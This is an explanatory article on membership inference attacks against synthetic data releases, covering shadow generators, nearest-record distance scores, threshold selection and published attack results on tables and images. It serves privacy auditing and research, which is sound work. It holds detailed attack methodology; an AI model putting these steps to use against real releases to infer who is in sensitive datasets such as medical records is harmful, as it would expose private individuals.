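# Threshold-based membership inference attacks on synthetic data

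## What a synthetic data release gives an attacker

A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in a body of data and then produces new data with similar patterns. For example, a model trained on a table of hospital patients, with one row per person, learns to write rows for patients who never existed. This output is called synthetic data, and an organisation that cannot publish its real records can publish synthetic ones instead. A membership inference attack tests how safe that is. The attacker takes one real person's record and tries to work out from the published synthetic data whether the model learned from that record.

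A Bayesian network stores how often values occur together in a few chosen columns, such as country and sex, and generates a new row by drawing one column after another from those frequencies. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random noise into candidate records, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from records step by step, so it can turn pure noise into a new record. None of these methods guarantees privacy. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as walking a tightrope, because synthetic data is a poor substitute for the original if it strays from it but may leak the original if it follows it very closely.

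Government bodies in the US, the UK and Israel have begun to release census data in synthetic form. In *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) count more than ten well-funded companies that sell the technology to businesses. Part of the appeal is legal. Synthetic data that truly protects privacy falls outside laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so its holder can share it freely.

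The Simulacrum is a public release of artificial cancer patient records that imitate those of England's National Disease Registration Service. According to Health Data Insight's *Background on the Simulacrum*, researchers can use it to write and test their analyses before they apply for access to the real, confidential data. Everyone in the real data has had a cancer diagnosis, so membership alone can be sensitive. An attacker already holds the record they are asking about, so a correct guess adds only what is true of everyone in the private data. Health Data Insight says that the Simulacrum contains no real patient information and cannot identify a real person, so this example shows only what an attacker could learn if a release of this kind did reveal who was in the private data.

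*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about clinical records and adds a reason to treat membership as the basic test. A good model of patients may reveal that a visible trait goes with a disease. Anyone can then guess at the health of people with that trait, including people who never gave their data. The data holder could prevent this only by making the model useless, but can limit the extra risk a person runs by letting their record into the training data. The ICO, the UK's data protection authority, warns in its guidance *Synthetic data* that some generation methods are vulnerable to membership inference.

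### The membership game

Researchers formalize membership inference as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the data holder. *Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guépin and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for synthetic data. The challenger draws n − 1 records from a population, excluding the target record, whose membership the attacker will try to infer. The challenger then flips a fair coin to decide whether to add the target record or another random record. The dataset has n records in both cases, so its size doesn't reveal which was added. The challenger trains a generator (the target generator) on the dataset and gives its synthetic output (the release) to the attacker, who answers yes or no to whether the target record was included. They play many rounds, and the share of correct answers measures the risk.

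A fair coin decides whether the target record is in the data, so an attacker who ignores the release is right 50% of the time. *TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) defines the base rate as the best success rate an attacker can achieve without seeing the release. If the target record had an 80% chance of being in the data, an attacker who always answered yes would be right 80% of the time, which would not be evidence of a leak. The even prior is a convention of simulated attacks, and the prior in a real attack can be much lower. For example, a person picked at random from a large city is very unlikely to be in one hospital's dataset of a thousand patients.

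Other papers choose the challenge record differently. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2021) defines a game in which the challenger trains the model first, then flips a coin to pick either a random record from the training data or a fresh one from the population. This measures how exposed records are on average. A game with a fixed target record instead measures one person's exposure, which can be far higher than the average if their record is unusual.

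Meeus and colleagues define a procedure as differentially private if swapping any one record changes the probability of any possible outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where the data holder chooses ε. The protection comes from random noise, usually added during training. A smaller ε gives stronger protection and a lower limit on how well any attacker can do in the membership inference game, but it makes the data less useful.

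### Scoring the guesses

Suppose an attacker has 100 target records. Half are members, meaning they were in the generator's training data, and half are non-members. The attacker flags 30 of the 50 members and 10 of the 50 non-members as members. The table gives the usual measures for this attack and for the same attack on a group of 100 records with only 10 members, where it flags 6 of the 10 members and 18 of the 90 non-members.

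| Measure | Definition | 50 members, 50 non-members | 10 members, 90 non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of members flagged | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of non-members flagged | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of TPR and 1 − FPR | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Precision | Share of flagged records that are members | 0.75 | 0.25 |

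Accuracy is higher in the last column although the attack is no better, and an attacker who always answered no would reach 0.90 there. Balanced accuracy stays the same, so it is the safer figure when the groups differ in size. Precision falls from three correct flags in four in the first group to one in four in the second, and precision is what matters to someone who intends to act on a flag. Some papers call the true positive rate "recall", and some report TPR minus FPR as "advantage" (0.40 here, where 0 is chance).

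All these figures depend on the cut-off the attacker uses to decide whether a record is a member. Most attacks compute a score for each record and compare it with this cut-off, called the threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores separate members from non-members without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random member scores as more member-like than a random non-member. If two members score 9 and 4 and two non-members score 6 and 2, the member scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

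An attack that performs poorly on average can still expose some people, so many papers also report the TPR at a fixed, low FPR. For example, if an attack is tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members with a threshold strict enough to flag only 10 non-members, its FPR is 1%. If it also flags 50 members, its TPR is 5% and its accuracy is 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but 50 of the 60 people it flags are members.

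### What the attacker knows

How well an attacker can do depends on what they hold besides the target record. Four levels cover most of the literature.

| Level | What the attacker holds |
|---|---|
| No-box | The release only |
| No-box with auxiliary data | The release, and other real records, ideally from the same population as the private data |
| Black-box | All of that, and the target generator's training procedure, which the attacker can run on any data |
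| White-box | All of that, and the trained parameters of the target generator |

Attacker names need care, especially "black-box", because papers define it differently. For Shokri and colleagues, it means sending queries to a trained model and seeing its outputs. Cormode and colleagues use it for an attacker who can draw fresh samples from the trained generator. In Chen, Yu and colleagues' *GAN-Leaks* (2020), the "full black-box" attacker sees generated samples and nothing else about the generator, while *MIA-EPT* (2025) uses "pure black-box" for an attacker with the release and auxiliary data. For Houssiau and colleagues, the black-box attacker can run the generator's training procedure on any dataset. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (2024) further distinguishes between being able to run the procedure and knowing how its code works. Two "black-box" accuracies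 may therefore describe attackers with very different capabilities. From here on, "black-box" means, as in the table, that the attacker can train copies of the target generator but cannot query or inspect the original.

The threshold attack needs this black-box level, and researchers disagree about how realistic that is. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026) argue in *Finding Connections* that a data holder is unlikely to disclose anything about the generator, so the no-box levels are the relevant ones for a release. In *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), writing from the synthetic data company Gretel, likewise call many industrial settings essentially no-box. Houssiau and colleagues reply in effect that, for security, the procedure should be assumed known, since protection should not depend on its secrecy. Commercial practice is also moving towards more access.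 Ganev and De Cristofaro describe early products that made one synthetic dataset and then discarded the model, and newer ones that let customers query the model directly.

It seems prudent for a data holder deciding whether to publish to assume that an attacker knows the generation procedure, since many generators are open-source packages that anyone can run. The auxiliary data is harder to get. Steier and colleagues call it a strong and arguably unrealistic assumption that an attacker has samples closely resembling the private data. The quantities can also be large. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) points out that Meeus and colleagues attacked generators trained on 1,000 records each but needed 75,000 records in all to evaluate the attack.

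### Why the attacker has to build a score

An attacker with auxiliary data and access to the training procedure can practise on models they train themselves. Shokri and colleagues introduced this idea in 2016 to attack classifiers, which sort a record into one of several classes and return a confidence value for each class. Classifiers often behave differently on records they were trained on, but an attacker does not know in advance how a given model's behaviour will differ. Shokri and colleagues therefore used their own data to train "shadow models" that imitate the target model. Because they knew which records each shadow model had seen, they could train a second program to recognise the confidence values typical of members. When the target classifiers were trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against those built with Google's commercial service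 and 74% against those built with Amazon's.

The method does not apply directly to a synthetic release. A release is a table of records or a folder of images, so the attacker cannot submit the target record and read off a confidence value. Chen and colleagues name this as a main difficulty of attacking generative models. Another difficulty they name is that GANs under-represent some of their training data, so a member may leave little trace in the output. The attacker has to construct a score from the release itself.

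The simplest score is the distance from the target record to the nearest synthetic record, though how to compute it for mixed column types or images is a separate question. Houssiau and colleagues reason that a record's presence in the training data should affect the synthetic data most near that record. An attacker can also count the synthetic records within a fixed radius of the target, or estimate how dense the synthetic data is around it.

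An attacker cannot infer membership from a target record's distance to the synthetic data alone, because a patient with very common values will lie close to some synthetic record even if the generator did not train on that patient's record. Houssiau and colleagues stress that even an exact copy of the target record in the release is a privacy violation only if the copy is more likely to appear when the record was in the training data. The attacker therefore needs to know how close members and non-members typically lie to the synthetic records, and can estimate both distances with a shadow generator, a copy of the target generator that the attacker trains on auxiliary data.

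An attacker can use shadow generators in two ways. In a per-record design, the attacker trains many of them with and without one target record and learns a rule that applies only to that record. Stadler and colleagues brought this approach to synthetic data in *Synthetic Data* (2020), and the strongest attacks on tables build on it, but it is slow. Meeus and colleagues needed roughly 1.5 to 6 hours of computing per record, which would take up to 250 days for a dataset of 1,000 records. In a pooled design, the attacker uses one or a few shadow generators to compute distances for many records at once, then uses those distances to set a single threshold for every target.

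The pooled design takes far less computation, which matters to anyone who publishes often. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that refreshes billions of records every week and cannot train many extra generators before each release. The paper describes tests based on nearest-neighbour distance as more popular in practice. However, the pooled design may be less sensitive. Scassola and colleagues, who work for the synthetic data company Aindo, rate simple distance measures as weak at detecting membership risk.

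### The attack in five steps

In its pooled form, the threshold attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker splits the auxiliary data into records that the shadow generator will train on (its members) and records held back from it (its non-members).
2. The attacker trains the shadow generator on the members, following the target generator's procedure as closely as possible, and has it produce synthetic data.
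3. For each of these members and non-members, the attacker measures the distance to the nearest record in the shadow generator's output.
4. From the two sets of distances the attacker picks a threshold, τ, that separates members from non-members as well as possible.
5. The attacker measures the distance from the target record to the nearest record in the real release, and answers "member" if it is τ or less.

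## Splitting the auxiliary data and training the shadow generator

The first two steps of the attack give the attacker a synthetic dataset whose training records they know.

### The pooled design

Niederhametner (2023), in the thesis *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, ran this design on four public medical tables of 80 to 3,428 records. Niederhametner randomly split each table into two halves, one standing in for the private data and the other for the attacker's auxiliary data, then split each half again.

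| | A generator trains on it | No generator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Private half | Members of the target generator | Non-members, for testing the attack |
| Auxiliary half | Members of the shadow generator | Non-members of the shadow generator |

A real attacker has only the bottom row. The top right part exists because a researcher needs some true non-members to check the attack's answers. The attacker's share of the work looks like this:

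```
POOLED DESIGN
Given:  A     = auxiliary records
        n     = number of records in the private data
        m     = number of records in the release
        Train = the target generator's training procedure and settings

1. Shuffle A.
2. Members          <- the first n records of A
   Non-members      <- the remaining records of A
3. Shadow generator <- Train(Members)
4. Shadow release   <- m records drawn from the shadow generator
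5. Keep the shadow release, the members (label 1)
   and the non-members (label 0).
```

The shuffle makes membership the only systematic difference between the two parts. If the attacker instead trained on patients from one hospital and held back patients from another, the held-back patients might lie further from the shadow release because the second hospital treats different people. The threshold would then separate patients by hospital rather than by membership.

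The other steps copy the target generator's type, settings, number of training records and number of synthetic records. Niederhametner assumes the attacker knows all four.

Each training record has more influence on a generator when there are fewer of them. Meeus and colleagues cite earlier work on machine learning models in which smaller training sets carried a higher membership risk. A shadow generator trained on 100 records could therefore fit its members much more closely than a target generator trained on 10,000. An attacker who is short of data should probably still train on n members and hold back fewer records. This makes the estimated false positive rate noisier, but it avoids changing the behaviour the attacker is trying to measure, as a smaller training set would.

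The type of generator and its settings affect how much leaks. PrivBayes is a Bayesian network generator that adds noise to guarantee differential privacy, with less noise at higher ε. Scassola and colleagues attacked a highly unusual record from Adult, a table of 1994 US census records. The AUC against PrivBayes was 0.51 with ε set to 10 and 0.80 with ε set to 1,000. An attacker who guessed the wrong ε would therefore misjudge how close members come to the synthetic data. Houssiau and colleagues describe an "uncertain-box" attack for an attacker who knows the program but not its settings. It draws the settings for each shadow generator from a distribution the attacker considers plausible.

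The number of synthetic records matters because the distance from a record to its nearest synthetic record tends to shrink as the release grows. If m synthetic values fall at random on a line of length 1, the average distance from a point to the closest one is about 1/(2m). Going from 1,000 values to 10,000 cuts that distance tenfold, for members and non-members alike. The effect is weaker in tables with many columns. With d numeric columns, the distance shrinks roughly in proportion to m^(−1/d), so with ten columns the same increase cuts it by about a fifth. A threshold set on a small shadow release would still be too high for a large real one, and the attack would label too many non-members as members.

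One shadow generator is enough to run the attack, but its distances reflect a single split and a single training run. The attacker can repeat the procedure with fresh splits and combine the results. *MIA-EPT* builds labelled members and non-members this way for several shadow diffusion models, though it does not score them by distance. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) studies predictive models, not generators. It trains each shadow model on about half the data, and every record is a member for exactly 128 of the models. Each record is therefore a member as often as a non-member, which reduces the effect of a lucky or unlucky split.

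A data holder testing their own generator can skip the shadow generator, because they already know which records are members. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) calls this a partitioning method and describes it as the most used in practice. The data holder trains the generator on, say, 80% of the private records, holds back the other 20%, and checks whether the training records lie closer to the synthetic data than the held-back records do. They would then normally retrain on all the records before publishing, so the generator they tested differs slightly from the one that produces the released data.

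### The per-record design

The per-record design asks what difference one particular record makes. Meeus and colleagues build their shadow datasets as follows.

```
PER-RECORD DESIGN, for one target record t
Given:  A, n, m and Train as before, with t not in A

Repeat many times:
1. D <- n - 1 records drawn at random from A
2. In half of the repetitions, add t to D.
   In the other half, add another random record from A.
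3. Shadow generator <- Train(D)
4. Shadow release   <- m records drawn from the shadow generator
5. Keep the shadow release, with label 1 if t was in D
   and label 0 if it was not.
```

Each label now applies to a whole release. The attacker can measure the distance from t to each shadow release and choose a threshold for t alone. The attacker can also train a classifier on other features of the releases, as the strongest attacks do.

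Meeus and colleagues used 4,000 shadow datasets of 1,000 records for each target. The datasets overlap, so this took fewer than four million auxiliary records. For Adult, they drew from a pool of 10,000 records, so any two shadow datasets shared about 100 records on average.

Niederhametner reduced the computation by training only two generators per target record, one with the record and one without it, and drawing many synthetic datasets from each. This made it possible to attack every record in the private half of each table, although the largest table still took around three weeks. However, two training runs can differ by chance, and with only one generator of each kind, the attacker cannot distinguish that difference from the effect of the target record.

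### What each design estimates

Let d(x, S) be the distance from record x to the nearest record in a synthetic dataset S. In its simplest form, the pooled design uses a single S and compares the share of members with d(x, S) ≤ τ to the share of non-members, which gives the average leakage over records. The per-record design instead tests one record x against many synthetic datasets, comparing how often d(x, S) ≤ τ for generators trained with and without x. This gives the leakage of that record, averaged over the training datasets it might have been part of.

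A single pooled threshold and per-record thresholds can give very different results for the same generator. For example, a patient with common values might lie at distance 0 from the synthetic data when they are a member and 2 when they are not, while a patient with rarer values lies at 3 and 5. Separate thresholds of 1 and 4 classify both patients correctly every time, but no single threshold does. A threshold of 1 misses the second patient whenever they are a member, and a threshold of 4 wrongly flags the first patient whenever they are not, so either one is 75% accurate. With ten patients spaced out like this (6 and 8, 9 and 11, and so on), any single threshold works for at most one patient and is no more than 50% accurate on the other nine. The best pooled accuracy is then 55%, while per-record thresholds reach 100%.

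Real distances are noisier than those in the example, but it shows why a pooled attack can score near chance on a generator that exposes individual people. But if a pooled attack does well, that is direct evidence that members tend to lie closer.

The per-record design needs many training runs to achieve its sensitivity. *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025) reports using 1,000 shadow models, and Scassola and colleagues needed 1,200 generator training runs for a single attack. The table scales the published figures to 100 target records.

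| Design | Generators per target | Generators for 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, one shadow generator | Shared | 1 |
| Per-record, Niederhametner | 2 | 200 |
| Per-record, *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Per-record, Scassola and colleagues | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Per-record, Meeus and colleagues | 4,000 | 400,000 |

Scassola and colleagues estimate that their shadow attacks also need extra records, roughly 20 to 74 times the size of the training set. The pooled design needs about twice as many records as the training set if its two parts are equal.

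As a compromise, an attacker could put all 100 targets into the auxiliary pool and randomly assign each one to shadow datasets, much as *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* does for predictive models. If each target had an even chance of joining each dataset, 1,000 shadow generators would produce about 500 releases with each target and 500 without it, using a hundredth of the usual computation. However, every shadow dataset would contain about 50 of the targets. If those are all unusual people, the shadow datasets would no longer resemble the private data.

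### Choosing which records to attack

Because attacking each target takes so much computation, per-record studies attack only a few records, and the choice of records strongly affects the result. Stadler and colleagues attacked ten records, half chosen at random and half chosen for a rare category or an extreme number. Houssiau and colleagues demonstrated their toolbox on one record, the least likely of a random 1,000. They calculated each record's likelihood by multiplying the frequencies of its values, which treats the columns as independent.

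Meeus and colleagues proposed a vulnerability score that takes all the columns together. For a record x in the real data, it is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

V_k(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, x₁) + d(x, x₂) + … + d(x, x_k)]

Here x₁ is the closest other real record, x₂ the next closest, and so on. They use k = 5 and attack the records with the highest scores. If a record's five nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, its score is 0.2. Computing the score requires no generator. On Adult, the results barely changed for k from 1 to 50.

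The reasoning is that a generator learns from many similar people in a crowded part of the data, so one more makes little difference. In a sparse part, the synthetic records near someone may depend heavily on that one person. To test this, Meeus and colleagues ran the same attack on ten records chosen by each method. They used two datasets, Adult and a sample of the 2011 census of England and Wales. The generators were Synthpop, which fills in one column at a time using decision trees, and BayNet, a Bayesian network. The table gives the mean AUC.

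| How the targets were chosen | UK Census, Synthpop | UK Census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rare or extreme value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest likelihood | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Highest vulnerability score | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Averaged over the four columns, the AUC rises from 0.62 for random targets to 0.84 for those with the highest scores, with the same attack and generators. A reader comparing two papers without checking how each picked its targets could easily mistake such a gap for a better attack or a leakier generator.

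Scassola and colleagues compared the record with the highest score (the outlier) to one with a median score. For Synthpop on Adult, the AUC was 0.79 for the outlier and 0.67 for the median record, while for BayNet the two were nearly equal (0.83 and 0.82). The attack did better than chance in every repetition for 19 of the 21 combinations of dataset and generator when it targeted the outlier, but for only 9 when it targeted the median record. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was zero, so in these tests knowing which generators exposed the outlier most did not help predict which exposed a typical person most.

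Experts disagree about whether to pick outliers. Pilgram and colleagues convened a panel of 13 privacy specialists, who reached a consensus that disclosure measures should cover all records rather than a pre-selected "vulnerable" subset. They worry that the selection may miss records that are even more exposed, and they do not recommend methods that are too slow to run on every record. Meeus and colleagues argue for examining the worst case because the GDPR requires a data holder to consider the protection of every person in the data.

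Both positions seem right about different uses of the number. Apart from sampling error, the highest AUC among ten outliers is a lower bound on the highest AUC in the dataset. A high value is therefore enough to show a problem, but a low one doesn't show that the untested people are safe. The highest AUC also gives a data holder little information about the average person's risk, which the pooled design measures.

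### Training shadows on the release itself

Medical and financial records are often specific to one place or condition, so an attacker may find no matching auxiliary data. In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker can use synthetic records instead. They ran per-record attacks on Adult and the UK Census sample, again with Synthpop and BayNet, with 1,000 training records and 2,000 shadow datasets. They targeted the ten records with the highest vulnerability scores in each dataset, so the accuracies below are for outliers.

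They compared four sources for the shadow datasets, using two attacks. A query-based attack counts the synthetic records that match the target on various subsets of columns, and a "target attention" attack feeds the synthetic records directly into a neural network.

| Source of the shadow datasets | Query-based attack | Target attention attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real auxiliary data | 77.1% | 71.8% |
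| 20,000 records sampled from the target generator | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| The published release of 1,000 records | 62.8% | 60.2% |
| Artificial upper bound | 85.8% | 81.2% |

With the third source, a release of 1,000 records is too small to yield thousands of different shadow datasets of the same size, so the attacker first trains a generator on the release and samples new records from it. Accuracy is only about three points lower than when the attacker samples freely from the target generator. Both accuracies are well below what real auxiliary data allows, but clearly above the 50% expected from guessing.

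Guépin and colleagues attribute much of the loss to what they call double counting. If the target record was in the private data, the release already carries some trace of it. The attacker builds shadow datasets from that release and adds the target record to half of them, but the other half, which should represent data without the target, also contains part of its trace. The two halves are therefore more alike than they should be. The attacker also learns to recognise the effect of adding the record a second time, whereas the real release shows the effect of adding it once. Neither problem arises if the target record was not in the private data.

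The researchers obtained the upper bound in the table by removing this problem artificially. Whenever the target generator had been trained on the target record, they trained an otherwise identical generator without that record and built the shadow datasets from its output. A real attacker can't do this, because it requires the private data and knowledge of whether the target record was used in training. Guépin and colleagues suggest that an attacker might instead delete the synthetic records closest to the target before building the shadow datasets, but warn that this could introduce its own bias.

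Evaluating such an attack also takes a lot of compute. Shadow generators built from one release are useful only against that release, so testing one target on 100 releases takes 2,000 × 100 = 200,000 shadow generators. With real auxiliary data, the same 2,000 shadow generators work for all 100 releases. Someone attacking a single release would need only about 2,000 in either case.

These results matter legally because whether data is anonymous under the GDPR depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. Guépin and colleagues argue that an attack using only the published data meets that description more easily than one that needs a matching set of real records. But their attacker still has to know how the target generator was trained.

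### Whether to assume that the attacker knows the generator

Critics object that publishers are unlikely to disclose anything about their generator. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Synth-MIA*, arguing that a publisher can defeat shadow attacks by withholding the details. Their example is an insurance company that checks a new applicant against a hospital's public synthetic cancer dataset without knowing which generator the hospital used. They also cite evidence that disclosing the generator substantially increases leakage, even when the generator is differentially private, and conclude that publishers should reveal as little as possible. Finally, they object to the computation needed to train many models for each target.

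The case for still assuming an informed attacker, as Houssiau and colleagues do, is strongest when a data holder is deciding whether to publish. They cannot take back a release once people have copied it, so details of the generator would have to stay secret for as long as the records are sensitive. Even without a leak, an attacker might succeed by trying the popular open-source packages one by one, and in the pooled design each guess takes one training run. The objection about computation therefore applies mainly to per-record attacks.

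A data holder who audits their own release already knows the generator, so they can test against an informed attacker without guesswork. Ward and colleagues' objection is stronger when someone uses the result to estimate what a typical outsider could do today. An attack that needs only the release and some reference records suits that purpose better.

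## Measuring how close a record lies to the synthetic data

With a shadow release in hand, the attacker gives every known member and non-member a score. The usual one is the distance to the nearest synthetic record:

d(x, S) = min { dist(x, s) : s in S }

Here dist is the function that measures how far apart two records are. If the synthetic records closest to x lie at distances 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, then d(x, S) = 0.4. A smaller distance suggests membership, so Houssiau and colleagues negate the distance so that a higher score means x is more likely to be a member.

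Researchers call this score the distance to closest record (DCR). They also use the name for a privacy metric that averages the distance over all the training records. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025) point out in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* that the metric involves no attacker and no non-members, so it does not measure privacy risk.

### Why training on a record brings synthetic data closer

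Ward, Wang and Cheng describe an overfitted generator as one that places extra synthetic records around each training record. They simulated this by making each synthetic record either a fresh draw from the population or, with probability q, a noisy copy of a random training record. They used 500 training records, 500 synthetic records and 40 numeric columns.

With equal numbers of training and synthetic records, each member is copied q times on average, and non-members are never copied. At q = 0.5, about 39% of members are copied at least once. If the copies are nearly exact, an attacker can flag those members without false positives but can only guess about the rest, which gives an AUC of about 0.39 + 0.61/2 = 0.70. The simulation gave a similar AUC of about 0.69, with a true positive rate of about 0.40 at a false positive rate of zero.

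The nearest-record distance lost its signal as the noise added to each column of the copies rose from about 0.7 to 1.5, where each column had a standard deviation of 1 in the population. With noise of 1 in all 40 columns, a copy no longer stands out because it lies about √40 ≈ 6.3 from its source, roughly as far away as the nearest of 500 unrelated records.

Chen and colleagues arrive at the same score by another route. They assume that a record is more likely to be a member if the generator is more likely to produce it, since training pushes the output towards the training data. A GAN has no formula for that likelihood, so they estimate it from k generated samples s₁ to s_k, where L is the distance function:

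P(x) ≈ (1/k) × [e^(−L(x, s₁)) + e^(−L(x, s₂)) + … + e^(−L(x, s_k))]

Each term shrinks exponentially with distance. Samples at distances 1, 4 and 6 contribute 0.368, 0.018 and 0.002, so the nearest one accounts for 95% of the total. Ranking records by that term alone gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the nearest sample, and Chen and colleagues found that including more terms made almost no difference in practice.

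The shortcut is less accurate when several samples are about equally close. At distances of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, the nearest sample contributes only 37% of the total. The assumption behind the estimate is a bigger weakness, since a generator may also be likely to produce a record simply because it is ordinary.

### Distance functions for tables

A table usually mixes numbers with categories, and there are several ways to combine them.

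- Normalised Hamming distance is the share of columns in which two records differ. As *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes, it ignores the size of numerical differences, so ages 50 and 51 are as far apart as ages 50 and 90.
- Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, first rescale the numeric columns and turn each category into its own 0/1 column, which is known as one-hot encoding.
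- A mixed distance adds the Euclidean distance over the numeric columns to the number of categorical columns that differ. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, describe this as the typical choice.
- Gower's distance, which *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* adopts, uses absolute differences for numbers, and 0 or 1 for matching or differing categories.

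The choice can change which synthetic record is nearest. Suppose the target record is a 50-year-old woman, and the release contains three records.

| Record | Age | Income (£) | Sex | Smoker | Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50 | 30,000 | F | No | Leeds |
| A | 51 | 32,000 | F | No | York |
| B | 75 | 30,100 | M | Yes | Hull |
| C | 50 | 60,000 | F | No | Leeds |

We first leave out the town. The scaled version divides each numeric difference by the column's range, for example 60 years for age and £100,000 for income. Record A differs from the target by 1/60 = 0.017 in age and 2,000/100,000 = 0.020 in income. Sex and smoking add nothing, so its distance is √(0.017² + 0.020²) = 0.03. We calculate the other distances the same way.

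| Distance function | A | B | C | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming, without town | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | C |
| Mixed, unscaled, without town | 2,000 | 105 | 30,000 | B |
| Mixed, scaled, without town | 0.03 | 2.42 | 0.30 | A |
| Mixed, scaled, with town | 1.03 | 3.42 | 0.30 | C |

Without scaling, income dominates the distance, and the nearest record to a 50-year-old woman who doesn't smoke is a 75-year-old man who does. Scaling fixes this and makes A the nearest. Adding the town then puts C ahead of A, even though C's income is twice the target's, because a different town adds 1 to the distance, as much as the entire range of incomes. If a column has hundreds of possible values, nearly every synthetic record is 1 farther away for this reason, and the few that match the target are much more likely to be the nearest.

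Standardising the one-hot columns, by dividing each by its standard deviation, makes this much worse. If two records differ in only one categorical column, the Euclidean distance between them is then 2.8 when that column has two equally common values and 63 when it has 2,000.

A match on a rare value may still be useful evidence, since a generator might produce a rare town mainly because someone in the private data lived there. The best distance function for a given table is therefore hard to predict, but an attacker can try several on the shadow release and see which best separates members from non-members. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025), which tests synthetic behavioural health data, allows either Hamming or Euclidean distance.

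The attacker must also choose which data to compute the scaling constants from. In their Synth-MIA software, Ward and colleagues use the synthetic or reference data, so that the attack does not gain an unrealistic advantage from the private records. A threshold attack should also use the same constants throughout. If the attacker rescales the shadow release and the real release separately, a distance of 0.3 may mean different things in the two, and the threshold won't transfer exactly.

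### Distance functions for images

The simplest image distance is pixel L2, which squares the difference at each pixel and adds up the results. It is sensitive to position. If a thin vertical line moves one pixel to the right, it no longer overlaps its original position, although a person would barely notice the change. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) instead compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from each image, and its distances match human judgement more closely.

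Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, tried three other ways to summarise images and measured the Euclidean distance between the summaries. Principal component analysis finds the main directions in which a set of images varies, and they kept the top 40 for small greyscale images. A histogram of oriented gradients divides an image into cells and counts the directions in which brightness changes within each cell. A colour histogram counts the pixels of each colour, regardless of their position.

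The choice of distance measure matters more in some studies than in others. Chen and colleagues compared pixel L2, LPIPS and a combination of the two in white-box attacks on four GANs trained on photographs of faces. For each GAN, the three AUCs were within 0.02 of one another. Hilprecht and colleagues found much larger differences when they tested whether an attacker could tell a set of members from a set of non-members on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Principal components gave 65% accuracy against a GAN and 73% against another type of generator, while colour histograms gave 51% and 50%, no better than guessing.

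### Counting synthetic records within a radius

Hilprecht and colleagues' Monte Carlo attack counts the synthetic records near x instead of measuring the distance to the closest one. For n synthetic records and a radius r (ε in their paper), the score is

f(x) = (number of synthetic records s with dist(x, s) ≤ r) / n

If 12 of a million synthetic records lie within r, the score is 0.000012. A version that gave closer records more weight performed about equally well.

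They propose two rules for choosing r. The percentile rule sets r at a low percentile of all distances between candidate and synthetic records. At the 0.1th percentile, for example, one pair in a thousand counts as close. The median rule sets r to the median of the distances from each candidate to its nearest synthetic record.

They tested the rules on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress each record into a short code and rebuild it. They trained both on only a tenth of the training images to provoke overfitting. The attacker received 100 members and 100 non-members as two unlabelled sets and had to identify which set contained the members. The attacker took the 100 images with the highest scores and chose the set that supplied more of them. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in per cent, where random guessing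 would achieve 50.

| Rule for r | VAE, principal components | VAE, oriented gradients | GAN, principal components | GAN, oriented gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 99.75 | 83.50 | 74.84 | 63.76 |
| 0.01% percentile | 91.75 | 82.25 | 71.94 | 66.11 |
| 0.1% percentile | 95.50 | 71.75 | 59.68 | 62.08 |
| 1% percentile | 58.50 | 54.00 | 51.61 | 59.73 |

These are early results on simple images and deliberately overfitted generators, so the comparison between rules is more informative than the accuracies. The accuracies are also for identifying whole sets of images. On single images, the Monte Carlo attack with principal components was right only about 60% of the time against the VAE. The whole set is still easy to identify, because such an attack puts about 60 of the 100 members among the 100 top-ranked images, and that number rarely drops below 50 by chance.

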